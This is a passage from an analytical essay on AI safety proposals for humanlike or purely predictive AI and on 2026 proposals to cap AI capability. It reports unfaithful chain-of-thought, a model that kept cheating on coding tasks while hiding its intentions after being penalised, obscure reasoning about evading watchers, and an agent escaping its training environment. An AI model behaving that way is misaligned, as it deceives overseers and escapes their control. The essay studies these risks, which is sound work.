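The replacement test is much harder to pass if the replacement works faster than the person. A commenter on *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* asked whether a system that writes long texts in seconds, at any hour, is still within the range of human capabilities. By Conjecture's standard, it usually isn't. A court can handle ten lawyers who each file a few motions a week. If emulations replaced them and filed a thousand a day, the court would stop working even if each motion were ordinary.

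Another critic argued that one emulation at human speed achieves nothing an employer couldn't achieve by hiring someone, whereas a thousand of them at a thousand times human speed would be a completely different AI system. Together, they would do a million years of thinking in a calendar year. Each would think for almost 17 hours in the minute a supervisor spent reading one message, and for 500 days while the supervisor was away for 12 hours. People have no record of colleagues who live through more than a year overnight.

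Defenders can point out that operators have powers over software that no employer has over staff. They can pause an emulation, reset its memory, return it to an earlier state, and run it through thousands of test scenarios. One reader with a background in neuroscience added that developers can read and edit every connection in the system. These powers could make up for some of the missing precedent. But arguing that an emulation is safe because operators control it is different from arguing that it is safe for the same reasons a person is.

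Hubinger and colleagues, by contrast, would call a system narrowly superhuman if its ability on single tasks were narrowly superhuman, even if it simulated many such minds for long periods. This is a sensible way to measure the ability of one mind, but whether a situation has human precedent also depends on how many minds are working and for how long.

### Do models think the way people do?

The most ambitious attempt to copy human thinking from data is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. They fine-tuned an open language model with 70 billion parameters on the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. In almost every experiment, Centaur was better than existing psychological models at predicting the choices of people who were not in its training data. It also generalized to new cover stories, altered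 tasks and entirely new kinds of experiment.

Critics replied that a model can predict people without thinking like them. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues found that Centaur could recall as many as 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, while people usually manage about seven. A research scheme that replaced its volunteers with Centaur would therefore fail Conjecture's test.

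*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova and colleagues, 2025) shows that the model Centaur predicts a person's next choice well when it can see the choices that person has already made. When Centaur has to act as the participant and build on its own earlier choices, its behaviour diverges systematically from that of people. We should expect this when small errors accumulate, so high accuracy one step at a time is poor evidence about how well a model will emulate a long chain of human reasoning.

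People's thinking may also be less explainable than cognitive emulation requires. In a comment on Conjecture's proposal, an amateur chess player said that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, seemed to play much as they did. The player relied on a strong but unexplainable sense of which moves were good, and looked only a few moves ahead. If this is right, an accurate emulation of a chess player contains a lot of Magic, and a transparent chess program doesn't reason like a human. Conjecture's footnote is consistent with this and contrasts AlphaZero with the older program Deep Blue, which took a lot of specialised human work and was far weaker.

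A 2026 system shows that fully readable reasoning can be quite capable without being very humanlike. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes AlexNot, a program that solves abstract visual puzzles without a neural network. For each puzzle, it searches for the short program that best accounts for the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with a neural network from the previous year's competition, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

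The design draws on cognitive science, and people can read all of its reasoning. But it finds its programs by evolutionary search, repeatedly varying and selecting candidates, and no person solves a puzzle by doing that on a large scale. Its users can check its final answer, but they can't use their knowledge of people to predict which puzzles it will fail to solve.

### Is the written reasoning the real reasoning?

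Process supervision depends on the written steps being the ones that produce the answer, but several experiments show that they may not be. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the right choice was always "A". Models then tended to choose A for new questions and wrote plausible reasons that never mentioned the pattern. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

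Newer models that write long chains of reasoning before answering are more likely to disclose what influenced their answers, but they still often leave it out. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer into questions. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

Anthropic's study of a smaller model's internals found a gap between how the model did arithmetic and how it explained it. When the model correctly added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit exactly. But when asked how it got 95, the model described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which it had not used.

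People also misreport their reasons. In a 1970s study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Most shoppers preferred pairs further to the right, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. A model that misreports its reasons therefore has plenty of human precedent, but this should not reassure a supervisor much, because people know a good deal about why other people misreport and almost nothing about why a network does.

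In 2025 METR, which evaluates AI systems, repeated the hint experiment with hints too complicated for a model to use without working them out in writing. The written reasoning almost always showed that the model had used them. This suggests that supervisors can learn most from written reasoning on difficult tasks, where they need it most, and least on decisions that a model can make in one pass.

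Reinforcement learning can make the text less readable, because it rewards any sequence of tokens that leads to a good result, whether or not it is in ordinary language. DeepSeek found in 2025 that R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of human-readable reasoning, mixed languages within a single solution and was hard to read. The same year, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI published stranger text from an OpenAI model deciding whether to cheat on a task. The text repeats the phrase "they parted illusions" between remarks about watchers who can't see the model's reasoning. A reader can tell that something is wrong, but not what step the phrase stands for.

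Training a model to write acceptable reasoning may make this worse. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that one of their models wrote openly about its plans to cheat on coding tasks. When they penalised it for such thoughts, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Supervisors who reward humanlike steps therefore risk getting humanlike text from a process that isn't humanlike. This is a reason to ask, as Conjecture did, for an understanding of the underlying process as well as the transcript.

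### Objections and replies

Many readers of Conjecture's proposal complained that nobody could act on it. One commented that if people knew how to build humanlike systems without Magic, there wouldn't be much of an alignment problem left. *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* asked what the building blocks were and what would count as an experiment. Conjecture promised a follow-up within a couple of weeks. Someone later asked whether it was still coming, and the discussion ends without an answer. The company had said from the start that it was withholding technical details because others were racing to build powerful AI. That may have been prudent, but it left outsiders with no way to judge the idea. Some readers still welcomed the proposal because it was so different from other approaches.

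The three authors also doubted that understanding a system now would let anyone predict it later. Someone who fully understood a two-year-old's brain would know what the child can do, but not what that person will do at 30. Developers could address this by stopping the system from learning after its tests, but this would make it less useful. The authors had a similar doubt about giving emulations new goals. An employer can pay people to do something different, but this changes their incentives, not what they want, and nobody knows how to replace the goals of an equally intelligent neighbour.

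Another objection is that cognitive emulation is harder to build than general AI. People tried for decades to build AI from parts they understood, and it never worked nearly as well as deep learning. One commenter estimated that brain-like systems would need 10 to 15 years, while other developers would reach dangerous capabilities in about five. A more hopeful reader pointed to the human genome project, where a rival team started years later with a different technology and finished at about the same time. But both teams knew exactly what they had to produce, and the builders of a cognitive emulation don't. Conjecture accepted that its path was slower, and Leahy and Alfour's roadmap assumes that society decides not to go straight for superintelligence. How much people lose by accepting such limits is a separate question, which also applies to restricted prompts.

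The deepest objection is that being humanlike does less to make a system safe as the system becomes more powerful. People understand one another because they share a vast unspoken background. Someone who reaches for a coffee cup makes sense to anyone who uses cups. A system that shares this background would be easy to understand, but its operators could make it far more capable with small changes, such as copying it, speeding it up, or letting thousands of copies share their best ideas. A system that lacks the background is hard to understand, and although its operators may become familiar with its behaviour, that familiarity fails when conditions change.

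Cognitive emulation accepts the first risk to avoid the second. This is a reasonable choice if operators refuse to scale the system up, but its safety then depends on their restraint, which the humanlike design does not enforce.

Some researchers deny that safety requires humanlike thinking. Image classifiers make errors that no person would make, such as mistaking a subtly altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus, and most of the time this does little harm. A system with strange motives could likewise be safe if it followed instructions and its oddities never led it to seek power. But someone has to know in advance which situations would bring out the dangerous oddities. Past human behaviour gives some idea of what those situations are for a person, but developers would have to find them by testing for an alien system.

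## What capability is given up

Restricting prompts costs whatever useful work the forbidden prompts would have produced. Hubinger and colleagues judge that cost against two levels of human ability.

### Median human and max human

The median human level is what an ordinary person would be likely to produce. The term makes most sense for people who do the job, because the median person can't review a clinical trial. The max human level is the most that any conceivable group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, which Hubinger and colleagues suggest is five years. Prompt A, the statistician's review, requires roughly the median level of a profession. Prompt B, the research team's final report, requires something near max human, and Prompt D, the superhuman report, is above max human by definition.

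Hubinger and colleagues expect that, without precautions, prompts become unsafe as soon as they ask for more than the median human would produce. Users can raise that limit towards the level of the most capable humans by choosing a safer date, adding conditions that delay AI, or splitting the work into separate prompts. These methods can't raise it further, because a result beyond what any human society could produce almost guarantees that the model will predict an AI author.

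A prompt can also become dangerous well below max human capability, because perfect conditions are rare. Suppose a model assigns a 1 in 100,000 chance to a hundred leading specialists getting five years and unlimited money to work on one problem and then reporting success. If it assigns a 1 in a million chance to a hidden AI, then by the earlier odds formula, the chance that a hidden AI is behind that report is about 9%.

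Human authors also become riskier as they become more capable. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a brilliant biologist whose beneficial invention happens to make engineered pandemics more likely. A perfect imitation of that biologist would be just as dangerous.

### Asking for less

Hubinger and colleagues use "ask for less" to mean that a prompt should request only what the model can already do. A user finds that limit with the search described earlier, trying less and less probable conditions until the results stop improving.

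The table shows invented results on 100 test problems with known answers, with the starting chance of a hidden AI again assumed to be 1 in a million.

| Author described in the prompt | Chance that people would fit the description | Chance of a hidden AI | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working specialist | 1 in 2 | 0.0002% | 41 |
| One of the best specialists | 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 58 |
| Leading team with a year to work | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 64 |
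| Same team with five years and unlimited money | 1 in 1 million | 50% | 64 |

The rule selects the third row. But the user had to try the fourth row to learn that it was no better, and half of the fourth row's answers might have come from a hidden AI. Users therefore also need a fixed limit on risk, and should stop there even if the results are still improving.

The measurements also have to be precise. With 100 problems, chance alone could easily produce the difference between 58 and 64, so this user may have accepted 100 times the risk without gaining any capability. And success on the test may not carry over to unsolved problems, which are the ones that most need a brilliant author.

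Hubinger and colleagues hope that max human ability will be enough for the most urgent work. They think the first AI systems able to transform society may be less capable than that, and that people could use those systems to help align the next, more powerful ones. They admit that the method stops working once models are far enough beyond people. For this to work, work between the median and max human levels must also be able to reduce AI risk substantially, in a way that median work couldn't.

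One such use might be to ask the imitated researchers how to prompt the model safely. People are more likely to make progress on that question than to solve the whole alignment problem, so an answer is weaker evidence of a hidden AI. But the researchers might reply that no safe way exists, and by then a cautious developer that had counted on a better answer could have wasted its lead over competitors.

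Hubinger and colleagues also consider exceeding max human capability by letting the model predict AI authors while making those authors more likely to be aligned. For example, a prompt could describe a world where all the major developers had adopted a certain safe design. But the user would need a good idea of what that design was, which raises the question of why nobody had simply built it. Hubinger and colleagues think the approach is more promising as a backstop in case an attempt to exclude AI authors fails.

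### How much did superhuman prompts ever deliver?

The most direct tests come from models trained on recorded games. In 2021, Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced the Decision Transformer, which learns to predict actions from records of play in which each step is labeled with the total reward still to come. A user asks for a high total, and the model predicts the actions that would go with it. In the video game Pong, the model's score closely tracked the score requested. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the model could beat the best episode in its training data when the researchers asked for a higher score than any it had seen. They reported such gains in some games but not in most.

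A larger version by Lee, Nachum and colleagues in 2022 learned 41 Atari games at once. It reached about 126% of the human benchmark, compared with about 101% for the play it had learned from. Instead of demanding a fixed score, the researchers had the model estimate how likely each possible score was, then shifted the weight towards the higher ones:

P(score | expert) ∝ P(score) × exp(κ × score).

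The constant κ sets how strongly the request favors high scores. A score that the model gives almost no probability keeps a tiny weight, so this method automatically lowers the score requested.

Theory explains why the gains were modest. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in 2022 that this kind of conditioning finds good behaviour when the world is nearly predictable and the requested score already occurs in the data. Their guarantee weakens in proportion to 1/α, where α is the probability of that score, much as the bound on bad outcomes weakens as a prompt becomes less probable.

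Luck causes a further problem, which Paster, McIlraith and Ba described the same year. Suppose half the players in a game take a safe 5 points and the other half take a gamble that pays 100 points 1 time in 100 and otherwise loses 10. Everyone who scored 100 gambled, so a model asked for 100 points will always gamble, losing 8.9 points on average. A prompt for the investor with the best returns in history could similarly select a reckless author.

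Chess offers a clearer measure of skill. In 2024, Adam Karvonen trained a language model on records of online games and found that it had learned to estimate the players' ability from their moves. After 20 random opening moves, the model won only about 17% of its games against a weak chess program, apparently because it was predicting the play of someone who would open that badly. Adding a signal for high skill to its internal activity raised this to about 43%, but made little difference in games with normal openings. The random opening had kept the model from using skill it already had.

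*Transcendence* (2024), by Zhang and colleagues, tested whether a model can beat everyone it learned from. They trained chess models only on games between players rated below a set limit. With the limit at 1,000, a beginner's rating, the model played at roughly 1,500 when set to choose its most probable moves more often. The advantage shrank as the limit rose.

A model can outplay everyone it learned from without imitating a superhuman player. If many weak players each find the best move 40% of the time and make each of five different mistakes 12% of the time, the best move is the most common one, and a model that always plays it will do better than any of them. This works only when the players' mistakes differ, because the model will repeat a mistake that most of them make. The method doesn't require an improbable prompt, but always choosing the most likely move can produce a whole game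 that no person would play.

Tests with chatbots have mostly found that describing an expert adds little. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues tried 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions and found that adding a role did not improve accuracy. In *Playing Pretend*, a 2025 Wharton School report, Basil and colleagues asked six models graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Telling a model it was an expert in the subject made no significant difference, except with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling it that it was a layperson or a young child usually lowered its accuracy. Also in 2025, Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine models on 27 tasks. Expert roles usually helped or made no significant difference, but irrelevant details about the imagined person could lower the score by almost 30 percentage points.

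These experiments tested finished assistants on questions with known answers, so they don't show what an expert prompt does to a purely predictive model. Such a model may need the prompt much more, as the chess model needed a cue that its player was competent. But no experiment in this group found a prompt that reliably produced ability far beyond that of the people in the data. A developer who forbids prompts C and D, the article from 2050 and the superhuman report, may therefore give up very little capability.

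### Learning from results

Giving up reinforcement learning is a much larger loss for anyone who insists on a pure imitator. In 2017, DeepMind compared two versions of its Go program, one trained to predict human players' moves and the other, AlphaGo Zero, trained only by playing against itself and being rewarded for winning. The imitator was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours, because training on results had improved its play by moving it away from what people do.

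In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues thought this loss of capability mattered less for language models. Developers used most of their computing power for pre-training, and the researchers guessed that later training mainly brought out abilities the model already had. If so, a careful imitator would not be much less capable than a model with more later training. The researchers also warned that later training might turn a model into something other than a predictor, and then none of their methods for making it safe would apply.

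Progress since then has mostly gone against that guess. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pre-training loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any further training) but scored 127 and 149 for overall capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 predicted text about equally well, although almost three years separated them. It concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pre-training, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

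Some evidence supports the older view. In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models matched or beat them when allowed many. In those experiments, reinforcement learning made good answers more frequent without adding new ones. Making existing answers more frequent still weakens the safety argument. If a model gives a certain answer once in 1,000 attempts and training makes it the usual one, the training has applied about 10 bits of selection, and it could have made something harmful more frequent in the same way.

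Whichever view is right, the case for realistic contexts assumes that the model does what the person in the prompt would do. But a model trained on results does what earned high scores, and uses the prompt to identify the task. Given prompt A, such a model may write a better review than any statistician would, by a method no statistician uses. The persona experiments are consistent with this, since calling a finished assistant an expert added almost nothing to what it already did.

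A developer could forbid reinforcement learning as well as unrealistic prompts. That would restore the argument but give up about 22 points on the scale Lorica uses, if o3 is the comparison.

### Proofs that no person had found

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. The claim, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, is that certain easily defined formulas need an impractically large number of additions and multiplications to compute. Researchers had been trying to prove it since the late 1970s. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks each logical step.

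The evidence suggests that both stages of training contribute to what such systems learn. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI links its mathematics breakthroughs to a model that had reached a certain level of skill at predicting text. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that other methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the second stage, in which reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Neither account includes an estimate of how much each stage contributed to a given proof.

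Training on results works well for mathematics because a checker can mark every attempt right or wrong, however strange the reasoning. Imitation works less well. Most documents that claim to solve a famous problem are wrong, so a model that accurately predicts such documents will usually write a wrong proof.

A realistic-context rule might still allow someone to ask for a proof of a problem that has been open for 47 years. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, gives about a 1 in 49 chance of a proof in the next year, or 5.6 bits. If the chance of a hidden AI started at 1 in a million, it would rise to only about 1 in 20,000. A prompt that described ten independent proofs of similar difficulty in the same year would carry about 56 bits, far beyond any safe limit. Asking for the proofs in ten separate prompts would keep each prompt within the limit.

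This estimate works only for a model whose information stops before 2026. A model that has information about these proofs, which AI systems wrote, will predict that an AI wrote the next one too. Mathematics is now where chess was by 2022, when an exceptionally strong game was good evidence that a machine had played it. The most likely author would be a well-known company's AI rather than a hidden one with hostile goals, but it would still lack human precedent.

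Hubinger and colleagues considered accepting only machine-checkable proofs, so that it wouldn't matter if a malign AI had written them. They thought this unlikely to work, because people can't formally check most of what they want from AI, and because checkers may have flaws, especially if a person also reads the output. This objection now has less force for pure mathematics, since checked proofs of major results exist and their truth doesn't depend on their author. A ban on superhuman systems in that field would sacrifice a great deal for limited protection. Their worry still applies to a plan for aligning future AI, because a clever document could mislead its readers and no program can check it.

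### Speed, copies, breadth and patience

A pure imitator under these restrictions would still be very useful. Suppose it writes 50 tokens a second, or about 37 words, and a statistician needs five hours for a 1,500-word review. The imitator would finish the same review in 40 seconds, 450 times as fast. If 100 copies ran day and night, they would write as many reviews as about 190,000 statisticians working 40 hours a week.

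Few organisations could use that many. If a person spent half an hour checking each review before anyone relied on it, the imitator would make that person ten times as productive, not 190,000 times. The rules on how people will use the answers would also limit how many copies could work unsupervised. Tenfold is therefore a reasonable guess at the gain for routine professional work with careful checking. A larger gain requires tasks where checking is quick.

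Breadth of expertise is easier to keep than other capabilities. Few people are expert in medical statistics, heart disease and Polish law at once, so a prompt describing such a person is improbable. But meetings of three specialists have plenty of precedent, and one model can play all three. Developers would still need to test whether the model combines the specialists' knowledge as well as real colleagues do.

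If a prompt presents the 300th review of a long night, a faithful imitator may produce the tired, careless work people do at that point. Users can avoid this by starting each review with a new prompt that describes a rested reviewer. This works for tasks that divide into independent parts, such as reading 10,000 papers for mentions of a side effect.

Research that builds on itself gains less from extra copies. If a tenth of a project's work has to happen in sequence, no number of copies can make the project more than ten times faster. Faster writing would help with that tenth, but feeding each answer into the next prompt would make the prompts increasingly improbable.

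The system would also be less honest with users about what they are talking to. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an accurate imitation of a human assistant will claim to be human. They suggest having a second model rewrite the answer so that it identifies itself as an AI, but they worry that this could make the prompt strange enough for the first model to imitate an AI author instead of a human.

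### Competitive pressure

Hubinger and colleagues consider both how much harder a method is to build and how much less the result can do. They thought this approach would be only slightly harder to build, since language models were already predictors and developers already prompted and fine-tuned them. They thought the main reason it might fail to compete was its limit to human ability. A further disadvantage is that an AI trained to act as an agent may manage its own time and attention better than a model that only predicts what a person would do. They did not think this ruled out the approach, because a good predictor also has to decide what to think about.

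In 2026 the competitive pressure comes mostly from systems trained on results. Constantin (2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*) reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its strongest models in September, after an agent broke out of its closed training environment. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A developer that used only imitators would face a similar disadvantage permanently.

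Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. In September, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A shared limit would reduce the penalty for caution, which could make a restriction to imitators easier for developers to accept.

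### The November 2026 proposal to limit AI

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, part of their reason is that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The defenders of cognitive emulation share that concern, but Altman and Brockman would allow AI to exceed people by an agreed margin, while an emulation is supposed to stay within human limits.

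Constantin notes that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, and what would happen if a company did not.

Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the shared measure, following Pachocki's proposal of 22 November. The prompt filters discussed earlier use perplexity under a fixed model to find unusual prompts, which score high. Pachocki instead proposed comparing models on a fixed set of text, where lower perplexity means better prediction. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI used a fixed set of text from its own codebase, kept out of training.

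OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual for training loss, GPT-3.5 predicted each token about as well as someone guessing among 2.7 equally likely options, and the third model about as well as someone guessing among 2.1. Cotra and Denain found that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. At the recent pace, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months.

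A limit on this number doesn't show whether a prompt is realistic. GPT-3.5 could write a harmless story from prompt D, while a model at 0.70 could infer far more about prompt A's author than any person could. Limiting skill would still help indirectly, because a better predictor can better guess what a malign AI would write. To protect against both risks, developers would need to control the model and the prompt separately.

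Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 900 on a text, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200. Their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75, although they predicted the text equally well. Mowshowitz also mentions the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the recent acceleration may be an artefact of the measurement. He thinks this is unlikely but possible, since OpenAI had only a small amount of held-out text.

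Kaplan's reply of 4 December welcomed the data and added Anthropic's own, but identified three drawbacks in using pre-training loss as a limit. The most important is that it leaves out everything models learn from reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives his example in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 for capability against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable.

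His remaining objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. This objection should especially worry supporters of imitators, because a developer that relies on prediction alone can only improve its models by lowering the loss. Once it reached the limit, it could not improve them further, while its competitors could still use reinforcement learning.

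In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated that, among models whose weights anyone can download, those with equally good pre-training improved 52% as fast as the best models overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov stresses that this may not be true, especially once a limit had made later training the only way to improve.

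Kaplan would measure loss, the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Testing the finished model is most relevant to imitators, because it would show when a model given an ordinary prompt was doing work that no ordinary author could do.
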